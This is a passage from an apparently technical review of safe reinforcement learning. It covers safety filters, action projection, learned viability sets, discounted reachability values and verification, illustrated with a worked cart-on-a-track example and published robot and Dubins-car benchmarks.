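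The main test of CoLSafe-MDP used a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, where a cell was unsafe if its slope exceeded 29 degrees. CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP. Its search for reward took 35.04 seconds, compared with 75.85 seconds for SNO-MDP. SNO-MDP violated the constraint once and CoLSafe-MDP never did, but this difference is too small to rank them on safety.

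Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 safe states, nearly three times the 674 that SNO-MDP certified. The larger figure can't be right for the grid they describe, which has only 1,600 cells. A sixth of those are unsafe, so an algorithm could correctly certify only about 1,333. If the figure of 674 is correct, CoLSafe-MDP could have correctly certified at most about twice as many. Some of the remaining difference may come from how SNO-MDP was run. Murali and colleagues had to change its published settings, and it ran with a rule that stops enlarging the safe set once the best policy no longer leads to the set's edge.

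The value of L needs the same caution. Murali and colleagues carried over L = 0.08 from an artificial grid with random values. On the Martian map, g is minus the tangent of the slope. With cells one unit apart, L = 0.08 is valid only if the ground takes at least seven cells to steepen from flat to the 29-degree limit, and a crater rim could easily do so in fewer.

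## Projecting actions onto the safe set and what it costs

To use a safe set while the agent is running, a program has to turn it into a rule for actions. In each state, the agent may take only those actions whose next state stays in the set. For the viability kernel V, this gives the safe action set

SafeActions(s) = { a : f(s, a) ∈ V }

If chance affects the next state, every possible next state must lie in V. An agent that doesn't know V can use its certified set instead, provided every state in that set has at least one action that keeps the agent inside it. The cart's constraint set C doesn't meet this condition, because no action at (10, 12) keeps the cart inside C.

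At (−8, 8), the safe actions are −2, −1 and 0. A safety filter checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the agent proposes 2, the filter applies 0, the nearest safe action.

Suppose the agent starts at rest at the left-hand wall and proposes 2 at every step. Without a filter, this is the run that ends beyond the right-hand wall. With the filter, the cart goes through

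(−20, 0), (−20, 2), (−18, 4), (−14, 6), (−8, 8), (0, 8), (8, 6), (14, 4), (18, 2), (20, 0)

The filter changes the proposed action to 0 at (−8, 8) and to full braking at each of the next four states, and the cart stops at 20. It crosses the track in nine steps, and no safe sequence of actions is faster. If the filter used only the 199 viable states with a speed of at most 2, the same agent would need 21 steps.

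### Projection, replacement and masking

Action projection chooses the replacement by solving a minimisation problem for the proposed action a:

minimize ‖a′ − a‖² over all a′ in SafeActions(s)

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes action projection from two other methods, action replacement and action masking. Replacement switches to a safe action that need not resemble the one the agent proposed, such as an action from a backup controller or a random choice from the safe set. Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Action projection is unrelated to the set projections used in drawings, which drop a coordinate.

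These methods lead to different behaviour even when they use the same safe set. Suppose that at (−8, 8) the policy proposes the actions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The cart then executes the three safe actions with these probabilities:

| Method | −2 | −1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Backup controller that brakes fully | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
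| Random safe replacement | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Masking | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Masking preserves the policy's relative probabilities among the safe actions. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe action set, so the agent tries actions there far more often than actions inside the set.

The methods also need different knowledge. A backup controller needs only one safe action in each state, so it needs the least computation when the whole safe action set takes too long to compute. Akametalu, Fisac and their colleagues used this method on quadrotors, and SOOPER also uses it. Masking needs a large part of the safe action set, because otherwise the agent has too few actions to choose from. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions and a program that can solve the minimisation at every step. One common version, the control barrier function, limits how fast the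 safety margin may shrink as the system nears the boundary. Another version plans ahead to a known safe set and picks the plan whose first action is closest to the proposed action. If it finds no such plan at some step, it continues with the previous plan.

The nearest safe action also has to be unique. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the safe action set is convex, which guarantees this. A car heading straight for a pillar may break the assumption, because it can safely swerve hard left or hard right, but not steer anywhere in between. A proposal to drive straight then has two nearest safe actions, and a tiny change in the proposal can flip the car from one to the other.

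Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms. All three kept the system safe. Replacement produced the most reward on average, although it is the simplest.

### When the nearest safe action is not the best one

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) object in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that projection can spoil what the agent has learned. They consider Q-learning, in which the agent estimates Q(s, a), here the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent picks the action with the lowest Q, and the filter then projects that action onto the safe set.

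A single decision with two action coordinates, u₁ and u₂, shows the problem. Let the cost be

x² + y² + xy, with x = u₁ − 2 and y = u₂

and let an action be safe when u₁ ≤ 1. The cheapest action is (2, 0), which costs nothing but is unsafe. Its projection is (1, 0), which costs 1. But on the boundary, where x = −1, the cost is 1 + y² − y, and this is lowest at y = 0.5. The best safe action is therefore (1, 0.5), with a cost of 0.75.

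The term xy causes the loss. Because of it, the best u₂ changes once the filter has lowered u₁, but projection leaves u₂ unchanged. Without that term, (1, 0) would be the best safe action. With a single action coordinate, as on the cart, projection picks the best safe action whenever the cost function falls to a single minimum and then rises, and the safe actions form an interval. The objection therefore matters most for systems with several controls that affect one another, such as a car's steering and brakes.

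Gros and colleagues recommend skipping the projection and minimising Q over the safe actions directly:

π(s) = the action a in SafeActions(s) with the lowest Q(s, a)

This policy is provably the best safe one if Q is correct for all safe actions. Q can be wrong for unsafe actions, which the agent never takes and so has no data about. Updates to Q must also consider only safe actions. Each update adds the lowest estimated cost from the next state, and if that minimum included unsafe actions, it could come from an action that the filter will never allow.

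*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) also keeps both data collection and Q updates inside the safe set by basing them on a behaviour policy that takes only safe actions. This policy need not perform well, but it must be random enough to explore. The designer has to write it by hand or derive it from recorded data, which can be hard in some environments.

### Correcting the gradient

Many agents with continuous actions do not search for the lowest Q. They adjust the parameters θ of a policy π step by step, following the gradient of its expected cost. If a filter changes the actions, the gradient has to account for that. For a policy that always proposes the same action in a given state, Gros and colleagues derive

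gradient of the cost = E[ ∇π(s) · M(s) · ∇Q(s, a′) ]

where a′ is the executed action, ∇π is the slope of the proposal with respect to θ, and ∇Q is the slope of Q with respect to the action. The matrix M describes how the executed action moves when the proposal moves. If the filter did not intervene, M changes nothing. If it did, M removes the part of any change that points straight across the boundary, since the filter would undo it. In the example,

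M = [ 0 0 ; 0 1 ]

so only changes in u₂ count.

An agent that leaves out M can learn the wrong action. Suppose the policy in the example has one parameter and proposes (2 + θ, θ). The filter executes (1, θ), whose cost is 1 + θ² − θ. The correct slope is 2θ − 1, and following it leads to θ = 0.5 and a cost of 0.75. Without M, the agent also counts an imaginary benefit from raising u₁ and calculates a slope of

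(θ − 2) + (2θ − 1) = 3θ − 3

This is zero at θ = 1, where the filter executes (1, 1) at a cost of 1. If the agent started at θ = 0, the cost was already 1, so training has not reduced it.

A random policy needs a different correction. It draws a proposal a from a probability distribution, and the filter maps many proposals to the same point on the boundary. The executed actions then have no ordinary probability density there, so the usual gradient formula breaks down. Gros and colleagues prove that the agent can avoid the difficulty by using both actions:

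gradient = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, a′) ]

The first factor uses the probability of the proposed action a. The second factor is the advantage A, which compares the cost of the executed action a′ with the average under the filtered policy. The agent only has to record both actions.

These results show that an uncorrected learner can end up with a worse policy, but not how much worse it is likely to be. Gros and colleagues say the loss depends on the problem, and they do not measure it. Their only experiment applies the correction for random policies to a small simulated system with two state variables.

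### The reply, that a filter need not lower the best performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* argues that an agent can learn as if there were no filter and still reach the best safe performance. The paper treats the filter as part of the environment. When the agent proposes action a in state s, the environment executes φ(s, a), and the agent receives the resulting reward and next state.

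Their theorem requires a perfect filter, which satisfies two conditions in every state of V:

φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever a is

φ(s, a) = a if a is already safe

Here a safe action is one that keeps the system in the full viability kernel, so the filter must never reject an action from which the agent could have stayed safe. The theorem also assumes that V is closed and contains at least one state, that every episode starts in V, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. There are some technical conditions on measurability as well. It then establishes three results:

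- The system never leaves V during training, whichever learning algorithm the agent uses.
- An algorithm that is proven to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place.
- If the learned policy comes within ε of the best reward in the filtered environment, then running it through the same filter comes within ε of the best reward that any policy can earn without ever risking failure.

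The third result follows from the definition of the filter. Every output of φ is a safe action, and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. So in every state

max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[later reward] } = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[later reward] }

The filtered problem therefore has the same best values as the problem restricted to safe actions. The extended version of the paper, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), adds that the algorithm's usual conditions must still hold under the filter, including that the agent tries enough different actions in enough different states.

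The cart's run across the track fits the theorem. A policy that always proposes 2 would crash without a filter, but with a perfect one it is one of the fastest safe policies. The filter based on 199 states rejects safe actions, so it fails the second condition. For that smaller set, the same proof guarantees only the best performance within the set, which is 21 steps instead of 9.

### Where the two papers differ

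Gros and colleagues claim a loss of performance only for agents that learn without taking the projection into account, and, like Oh and colleagues, they aim to reach the best safe policy. Oh and colleagues nevertheless cite them among those who hold that enforcing safety limits the performance an agent can reach. The two papers make different assumptions about which action the agent links to the result. In the Q-learning that Gros and colleagues criticise, the agent learns Q for executed actions and extends it to unsafe proposals that it has never seen executed. In the method of Oh and colleagues, the agent records its original proposal with the result of the filtered action. In the two-coordinate example, it would learn that (2, 0) has a cost of 1 and (2, 0.5) a cost of 0.75.

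| How the agent learns | Proposal | Executed action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises Q over all actions, then projects | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Minimises Q over safe actions | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| Treats the filter as part of the environment | (2, 0.5), for example | (1, 0.5) | 0.75 |

The papers also use different benchmarks. Gros and colleagues look for the best policy within whatever safe action set the designer supplies, even if that set is a cautious approximation. Oh and colleagues compare with the best policy that never fails, so they need the largest possible safe set. Their theorem concerns the end of training, whereas the policy gradient corrections concern each update during training.

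Markgraf and colleagues, including Gros, prove that putting the filter in the environment and building it into the policy lead to the same optimal values. Both versions can still fail to reach those values in practice.

### Many proposals with the same result

In the example, the filter turns (1, 0.5), (2, 0.5) and (50, 0.5) into the same action. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. It does no harm if (1, 0.5) is the best action. But suppose the best value of u₁ is 0.5 and the policy proposes 3. The filter executes 1. A slightly smaller proposal, such as 2.9, gives the same result, so the agent has no sign that it should lower u₁ towards 0.5.

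If the filter is in the environment, the agent's estimate of Q should be flat beyond the boundary of the safe set and give no gradient there. If the filter is in the policy, the matrix M removes the same part of the gradient. This correction avoids a biased gradient, but it also keeps the agent from learning to propose actions inside the safe set again. With one action coordinate, M is zero whenever the filter intervenes, so the agent learns nothing from that step about which action to propose.

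The two versions differ in practice because the agent's estimate of Q is never perfect. A neural network's estimate tends to have some slope where the true function is flat, and that slope may lead back to the safe set. M is exact, so it always blocks that direction. Markgraf and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, controlling a building's heating, and steering a point past obstacles to a goal. With TD3, an algorithm whose policies are not random, the environment version was clearly better on every task except the pendulum. Several runs with the filter in the policy did not converge. With A2C, which uses random policies and estimates the value of states instead of actions, the two versions make identical updates.

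A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

penalty = w · ‖a − a′‖²

The penalty grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions, so it restores a slope towards the safe set. In principle it needn't lower the best achievable reward, because an agent that proposes the best safe action incurs no penalty. But a random policy that aims close to the boundary will sometimes overshoot and incur the penalty, so the agent may learn to stay further away. In the obstacle task, where the best path runs close to unsafe states, A2C did slightly worse with every remedy than without any. On the pendulum, a large w made the environment version much worse.

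For filters built into the policy, Markgraf and colleagues propose a second estimate, which predicts the future penalties of each proposal. The agent follows the gradients of both this estimate and Q. With this estimate or a simpler penalty on each sample, TD3 with the filter in the policy did at least as well on every task as the environment version with penalties, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. The environment version is therefore the better starting point for most designers, particularly if they have no easy way to choose w.

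### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task, a simulated car drives to a target inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall. They compared two filters with two unfiltered learners, CPO and a standard algorithm, SAC. When training SAC, they ended the episode after a violation.

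Both filters switch to a learned backup policy. The first uses a neural network's estimate of whether a state is safe. The second simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and permits the action only if the car stops within a fixed time without a violation.

Over five runs of each task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The filter based on the network's estimate allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered learner. On the Goal task, both filtered agents ended with about the same reward as SAC, and CPO caught up only after much longer training. On the Circle task, the agent with the simulating filter learned fastest and ended with a clearly higher reward than the others. A car that drives fast near a wall often crashes, and the filter prevented the crashes that would have ended the agent's episodes.

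These results show that a filter need not lower reward, but they do not test action projection, because both filters switch to a backup policy. The simulating filter is also not perfect in the theorem's sense, because it rejects any action from which the learned backup cannot stop the car in time, even if a better backup could. The comparison also leaves out the training needed to obtain the filter. The extended paper reports that the team trained the backup policy for 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the agents had for the Goal task. The violation counts cover only the training that followed.

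### Learning the filter and the policy together

The method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, called Dyna-SAuR, does use projection, and it learns the filter from data. In each state, a neural network cuts the space of actions with a flat boundary, and the filter moves any action on the wrong side to the nearest point on the right side:

minimize ‖a′ − a‖ over a′, subject to w · a′ ≥ b

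The network outputs one vector u of length less than 1, whose direction gives w and whose length sets b. Almost every action is allowed when u is near zero, and almost none when its length is near 1. For example, if the action is a single number between −1 and 1, u = 0.75 allows only actions of at least 0.5, while u = −0.25 allows only actions of at most 0.5.

The program trains this network in simulation, using a learned dynamics model. The network receives a reward for every step on which the system stays safe and the model's predictive uncertainty stays low. A small penalty on the length of u discourages the network from restricting actions more than necessary. The agent then learns its task through the filter, with an intervention penalty like the one Markgraf and colleagues describe. The data it collects improve the model, and the cycle repeats.

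The tests used a cart that had to carry an upright pole to a point near the end of its track, and a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six action coordinates. Over ten runs of each, Dyna-SAuR reduced failures at least a hundredfold compared with three other methods. On the cart, no run had more than one failure. Dyna-SAuR earned more reward than the other safe methods on the cart and about as much as the best of them on the walker. A similar learner without a filter earned more on both tasks, so safety did reduce reward in these tests.

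Some of the lost reward depends on how restrictive the filter is. When the researchers removed the penalty on the length of u, the cart's filter still prevented failures, but the agent earned less reward. The low failure counts also depend on data gathered beforehand without any safety constraint (30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker), and they exclude failures during that stage.

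### What a filter does to exploration

A filter limits the data the agent can collect. Yang and colleagues criticise filters for using constraints that are usually too strict, which leaves the agent a small region in which to look for high rewards. If the agent is still learning the safe set, the restriction also limits the data it can use to expand that set. With the 199-state filter, the cart never moves faster than 2, so the agent never observes how it behaves at higher speeds. Its ability to certify those speeds depends on how well it can predict fast driving from data on slow driving.

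The choice of replacement action also affects the data the agent collects. Projection at (−8, 8) takes the cart to (0, 8), and the agent then cannot try anything new until the cart has braked to a stop. A backup controller that brakes at (−8, 8) takes the cart to (0, 6) instead, where three actions are safe. But projection often takes the agent near the edge of the safe set, where a method that enlarges the set needs measurements.

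A filter can also improve the data by preventing runs that would have ended early. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that a filter for a drifting car sped up training and raised the average reward. At first the filter corrected the steering heavily, but the car still strayed so far from its path that episodes ended early. Later the agent proposed safer steering, the filter intervened less, and episodes lasted longer.

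The theorem of Oh and colleagues assumes a fixed filter that already permits every safe action, so it does not solve the problem of a small initial set. An agent that is enlarging its safe set has to update the filter as it learns, and each update changes the environment in which it has been learning. Dyna-SAuR therefore trains both the filter and the task policy from scratch in every cycle. On the cart, the region where its model was certain spread from the starting data to the distant goal, and the reward rose with it. On the walker, the region grew less and the reward levelled off, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of exploring in so many dimensions.

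## Whether learned safe sets can be trusted beyond a few dimensions

Dyna-SAuR's walker has 17 state variables. A grid with ten points per variable would have 10¹⁷ points and take up 400 petabytes, so the methods that computed the cart's exact sets do not work here. Reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network to estimate the safety value V(s), the worst future margin under the best actions. The program corrects this estimate at states for which it has data and relies on the network to generalize to the rest.

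### Why the exact equation is hard to learn

The grid method computes V(s) from the present margin m(s) with the equation

V(s) = min{ m(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

A learning program computes the right-hand side from its own estimate of the next state's value, which may be wrong, and uses the result as a target for V(s). With ordinary discounted rewards, such errors fade because the update is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the largest difference between any two estimates by a fixed factor.

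The safety equation has no such factor. If no margin is below −100, for example, constant estimates of −100 and −150 stay 50 apart no matter how many times the equation is applied. A good starting guess solves this problem on a grid, but a neural network keeps making new errors during training, and the exact equation may never remove them.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, restored the contraction with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

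V_γ(s) = (1 − γ) · m(s) + γ · min{ m(s), maxₐ V_γ(f(s, a)) }

Each update now shrinks the difference between two estimates to at most γ times its previous size. Reducing an error a hundredfold takes 44 updates with γ = 0.9 and 459 with γ = 0.99. V_γ approaches V as γ approaches 1, so a designer can gain accuracy only by giving up some stability in training, as *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. Programs therefore raise γ gradually during training.

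### What discounting does to the boundary

At (1, 8), the cart needs 20 units to stop and has 19. Even full braking takes it one unit past the wall, so the exact value is −1. The discounted values follow by working backwards from the state where the cart comes to rest:

| State under full braking | Margin m | V_γ for γ = 0.9 | V_γ for γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8) | 7 | 1.33 | −0.74 |
| (9, 6) | 9 | 0.70 | −0.82 |
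| (15, 4) | 5 | −0.22 | −0.92 |
| (19, 2) | 1 | −0.80 | −0.98 |
| (21, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

For example, the value at (19, 2) with γ = 0.9 is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−1) = −0.8. Each step back mixes in a tenth of the current margin, so by (9, 6) the value has become positive. With γ = 0.9, the equation marks both (9, 6) and (1, 8) as safe, although the cart cannot avoid crashing from either. With γ = 0.99, it marks both as unsafe.

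Discounting can only raise the value, because it mixes in the present margin, which is never lower than the worst margin from now on. The exact solution of the discounted equation therefore includes every viable state, but may also include some from which failure is unavoidable.

A higher threshold does not solve the problem. To exclude (1, 8) at γ = 0.9, the designer would have to require a value above 1.33. But V_γ(s) never exceeds m(s), so this rule would also exclude (20, 0) and (19, 0), where the cart can stand still forever.

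*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this way of inserting the discount "ad hoc", and several groups have looked for a better one. Chen and colleagues let the program look ahead a random number of steps and take the worst margin over those steps. The program also uses its own estimate for the last state, with a probability that falls as the look-ahead grows. One parameter then controls the stability of training, and another controls the accuracy. In tests on simulated and real humanoid robots, this method located the boundary better than the discounted equation.

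*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead discounts safe arrival at a known base set. A state's value is βᵀ if the agent can safely reach the base set from it in T steps, where β is the discount factor, and zero if the agent never can. Discounting doesn't move the boundary between these two kinds of state, because βᵀ is positive however large T is. A network trained to predict the value may still misplace the boundary, because values far from the base set are close to zero. With β = 0.99, a state 500 steps away has a value of about 0.007, which a small fitting error can make indistinguishable from zero.

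### Reward inside the set and recovery outside

Yu and colleagues proposed reachability-constrained reinforcement learning in 2022. Their agent learns the safe set and the task together, and its objective depends on which side of the boundary it starts:

if V(s) ≥ 0, maximize the reward while keeping the worst future margin at 0 or above

if V(s) < 0, maximize the worst future margin

Unlike a budget on average cost, this constraint applies to every starting state in the set. It also gives the agent an objective outside the set, where no safe action exists for a filter to choose. From (0, 10), for instance, the cart should brake fully to limit its overshoot to ten units past the wall. However, the agent has to use its own estimate of V(s) to decide which objective applies. If it wrongly places itself inside the set, it pursues reward when it should be limiting the safety violation.

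*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) retested the 2022 method on a simulated running robot with a speed limit. In two of five training runs, the robot ended up breaking the limit at almost every step. Across all five runs, it broke the limit on an average of 392 steps per episode, against a budget of 25.

Li and colleagues' own method keeps the two objectives but uses a diffusion policy, which builds each action by gradually refining random noise. Such a policy can represent several separate groups of safe actions, such as swerving left or right around a pillar, whereas one that spreads its choices around a single average can end up steering between them, into the pillar. On the running task, their robot's average number of steps above the limit rounded to zero. Its violations peaked within the first 100,000 of a million training steps, so it too learned partly by breaking the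 limit.

### Learned sets in late 2026

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, go a step further and combine reward and safety in one value. Leaving out disturbances, their equation is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · min{ r, K·m(s) } + γ · min{ r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), K·Q_safe(s, a) }

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and Q_safe is the discounted safety value of the policy the agent is learning. If an action leads to failure, Q_safe should be negative, which caps the total however large the reward is. If the action is safe, a large scale factor K keeps the cap from interfering. The program updates Q_safe faster than Q so the cap keeps up with the changing policy.

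Rao and colleagues first solved the equation exactly, without a network, for a point moving along a line. The point had to stay within one unit of the centre, while the reward drew it towards a place outside that range. With K = 20,000, the resulting policy matched the best safe policy. With K = 10,000, it lost 0.54 units of reward on average, more than the 0.30 lost by projecting each action onto the safe set. No version left the permitted range. The theory works on a table of about 60,000 states if K is large enough, but very large values of K can make a neural network's training unstable.

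Rao and colleagues then trained networks on 11 simulated tasks, such as hopping and walking, while an adversary pushed the robots. In 1,500 test episodes per task, the average cost rounded to 0.00 on seven tasks and was at most 0.03 on the others. If each failure adds 1 to the cost, 0.03 means three failures per 100 episodes. A conventional learned safety filter had an average cost of 0.35 on its worst task and usually earned less reward. The researchers acknowledge that approximating the values with networks breaks the strict guarantee, and that their theory does not make training safe.

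*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the discounted value with a set learned directly from recorded data. Its method, MoViL, is modeled on the grid procedure that deletes states with no action leading into the remaining set. Network k learns which states have a recorded action that leads safely into the set left by network k − 1. The training labels are 0 or 1, so they don't shrink as the horizon grows. A wrongly deleted state can never return, and its loss may cause other states to be deleted. MoViL therefore keeps any recorded state that the data show continuing safely for at least k more steps.

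For a Dubins car near a round obstacle, the paper compares the learned safe set with one computed on a grid of 331,240 points. Overlap is the number of states that both methods mark safe, divided by the number that either marks safe.

| Method | Overlap with grid | Unsafe states marked safe | Safe states marked unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
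| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

FVI uses the known dynamics, while FISOR learns discounted values from the same data as MoViL. All of FISOR's errors are safe states classified as unsafe. An exact solution of the discounted equation could only make the opposite error, so FISOR's errors must come from the learning. One likely cause is that FISOR estimates the value of the best action with a weighted average over recorded actions, which tends to fall short of that value. The grid, whose headings are 9 degrees apart, may also account for part of the disagreement for all three methods.

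MoViL met the cost limit of 10 per episode on all 17 of its other tasks, which involved simulated robots and cars. The average cost per episode was about 0.4 for the robots and 0.3 for the cars. But the average cost was above zero on 12 of the 17 tasks, so the learned sets did not prevent every violation.

*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) reports a better result on the Dubins car. One trained network was tested on nine arrangements of obstacles, many unlike those in its training. It marked no unsafe state as safe, within the accuracy of the grid, and caused no collisions. Every other method in the comparison failed in at least one arrangement, and failed more often as the number of obstacles grew.

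In these tests, though, the grid was available because the problem has only three dimensions. Solving a new arrangement on it took a quarter of a second or less. Researchers can thus measure a learned set's errors precisely only where they could have computed the set without learning. For a walker or a humanoid, they have to run the robot and count failures, which checks only the states the robot visits.

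### Safe sets learned from images

A robot with cameras receives images instead of a short list of numbers describing its state. A network called an encoder compresses the images into a latent state, and a second network learns the safety value of latent states. This works only if the latent state contains everything that affects safety. A single photograph of the cart would look the same at (0, 0) and (0, 10), but the cart can stop in time only from (0, 0).

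Tabbara and colleagues faced this problem in CrossSafe, their safety filter for two-armed robots. The encoder they used takes input from a single moment and does not explicitly represent speed, so they added the measured velocity of every arm segment. Their main change was learning one safety value for several robots, because an action that is safe for one may make another's elbow hit an obstacle. They trained the filter on four simulated robots and tested it on a fifth, across five tasks. It reduced collisions on the unfamiliar robot, but there is no exact safe set to compare the learned one with.

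The Dubins car also allows such a comparison for filters that take images. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that takes a picture of what the car should avoid, so the user can change the constraint without retraining. The researchers compared its safety values with a grid solution for 50 such pictures. They also started the backup policy from 250 states that were safe according to the grid, and the car stayed safe about as often as with a filter trained for one fixed constraint.

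*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) addresses the jerky corrections that image-based filters often make. In its Dubins test, the car avoided the obstacles in 41% of runs without a filter. When the safety value was trained to vary smoothly, the filter's average correction was 45% smaller than that of a filter that switches abruptly to a backup policy. Without the smoothness training, it was 13% smaller.

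### What one wrong state can do

Supporters of learned sets argue that there is no alternative for complex systems. The humanoid in Chen and colleagues' experiments has 37 degrees of freedom, each with a position and a speed, which makes 74 variables. Even a grid with only two points per variable would have about 2 × 10²² points. Nobody can compute an exact set at that size, so an approximate one that prevents most falls is more useful.

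Critics reply that a single state wrongly marked safe voids the guarantee, because the agent may enter it and find no safe action there.

Suppose a learned set for the cart contains all 621 viable states and, by mistake, (1, 8). That is one error among the 650 states in C that are not viable, or 0.15%, a lower rate than MoViL's. Let the agent start at rest at −19 and always propose 2. The cart goes through

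(−19, 0), (−19, 2), (−17, 4), (−13, 6), (−7, 8)

At (−7, 8), only the actions −2 and −1 are safe. The filter also permits 0 because of the false member, and picks it because it is the closest permitted action to 2. The cart then arrives at (1, 8), where it cannot stop before the wall, so it crashes on every run from this start.

The share of states that a learned safe set misclassifies therefore does not determine how often an agent fails. Errors in states the agent never visits do no harm, but an agent that earns more reward near the set's boundary will reach the misclassified states there. Searching for the action with the highest estimated safety can also favour states whose safety the network overestimates.

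The critics also object that an agent usually has to fail before it can learn where the boundary is. Li and colleagues' robot broke its speed limit most often early in training, and the recorded data for MoViL's Dubins test included trajectories that ran into the obstacle.

### Simulators and recorded data

Most of the systems described here learned in a simulator, where failures hurt nobody, but a program trained this way learns the simulator's safe set. On the cart, a simulator that left out the velocity disturbance of −1, 0 or 1 would wrongly mark 164 states safe, even if the network learned the simulated set perfectly. Training against an adversary, as Rao and colleagues did, helps only if the adversary can produce everything that will happen to the real robot.

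Learning from recorded data avoids causing new failures, but the recordings may contain too few failures to learn from. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose operators stop it just before a collision. The last recorded state satisfies the constraint, although the robot would have crashed without their intervention. Similarly, if somebody lifted the cart off the track at (10, 12), the record would contain no violation, and a program could treat every recorded state as safe.

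Xue and colleagues use a language model's general knowledge to make up for missing examples of failure. They give the language model a description of the constraint and instruct it to write a cost function that marks violations, and states near them, as unsafe. Their program tests this function on up to 100 recorded violations, if there are any, and has the language model rewrite it if it misses one or rejects too many safe states. The program then learns a model of the dynamics and uses it to simulate what would have happened after the recorded states. On data without violations, this method improved safety by over 400% by their measure.

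The method still has to predict crashes with a model whose training data may contain none. Its strongest theoretical result assumes that the true dynamics always lie among the model's predictions, which Xue and colleagues admit is rarely true in practice. Their weaker result allows for model errors, but it guarantees less as those errors grow.

Some researchers create the failures on purpose. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tests whether models that handle images and text can recognize failures. Of its 5,000 simulated robot trajectories, 88.6% contain at least one violation. Researchers can use such a collection to measure how well a detector works on the simulated scenes, but deliberately causing thousands of spills and collisions with real equipment would rarely be acceptable.

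### Verification and calibration

Formal verification would answer the critics most directly. A verifier only has to prove that every state in the learned set K satisfies the constraint and has an action that leads back into K. Any set that passes is safe, even if it leaves out many states in the viability kernel. For the cart's faulty set, a program could check all 3,110 state-action pairs (622 states with five actions each) and would find that state (1, 8) has no action that leads back into the set.

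A neural network's safe set usually covers a continuous region. Chen and colleagues note that training normally enforces the safety conditions only at sampled states, so a guarantee for the whole region requires separate verification. If the verifier divides the region into small boxes and proves the conditions for each, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the dimension, just as the number of grid points does. Another method restricts the safety function to polynomials that satisfy the conditions by construction, but the computation this requires also grows rapidly with the dimension. Both proofs apply only to the model of the dynamics they use.

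Li and colleagues prove a simpler result that needs no boxes. If the learned safety value is never wrong by more than ε, then accepting only actions with a value of at least ε excludes every unsafe one. But they do not know ε for their own networks and used a threshold of zero in their experiments. They say such a bound is hard to establish when the data keep changing during training.

Statistical calibration replaces the proof with a measured error rate. Conformal prediction compares the network's values with known outcomes at states held out of training. Suppose the network overestimates safety by more than 0.3 at only 10 of 1,000 such states. If 0.3 is subtracted from every value, the corrected values will overestimate safety at about 1% of new states from the same source. That rate may not hold for an agent that follows the filter, because the agent may visit quite different states and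 its policy changes as it learns.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the calibration while the robot is running. Its tests on an image-based Dubins car and a Safety Gymnasium car used a target error rate of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05. Under the standard rule, each wrong prediction lowers the filter's allowed error level by 0.04, and each correct one raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when one prediction in five is wrong. A wrong prediction may not cause a crash, but the rule controls only the long-run average error rate, and the filter becomes more cautious only after an error.

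A robot with a very low measured failure rate can still fail. If it completes 3,000 independent test runs without a failure, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one run in 1,000. At exactly one in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 runs would be 63%. That rate may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that sometimes drops a box, but not for a car.

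Another way to rely less on the learned set is to check each action in simulation as it comes up, as the filter of Oh and colleagues does. The simulation follows one path from the current state instead of certifying a whole region, so it remains practical in many dimensions. The filter still needs a simulator that matches the robot and a backup policy that can stop the robot.
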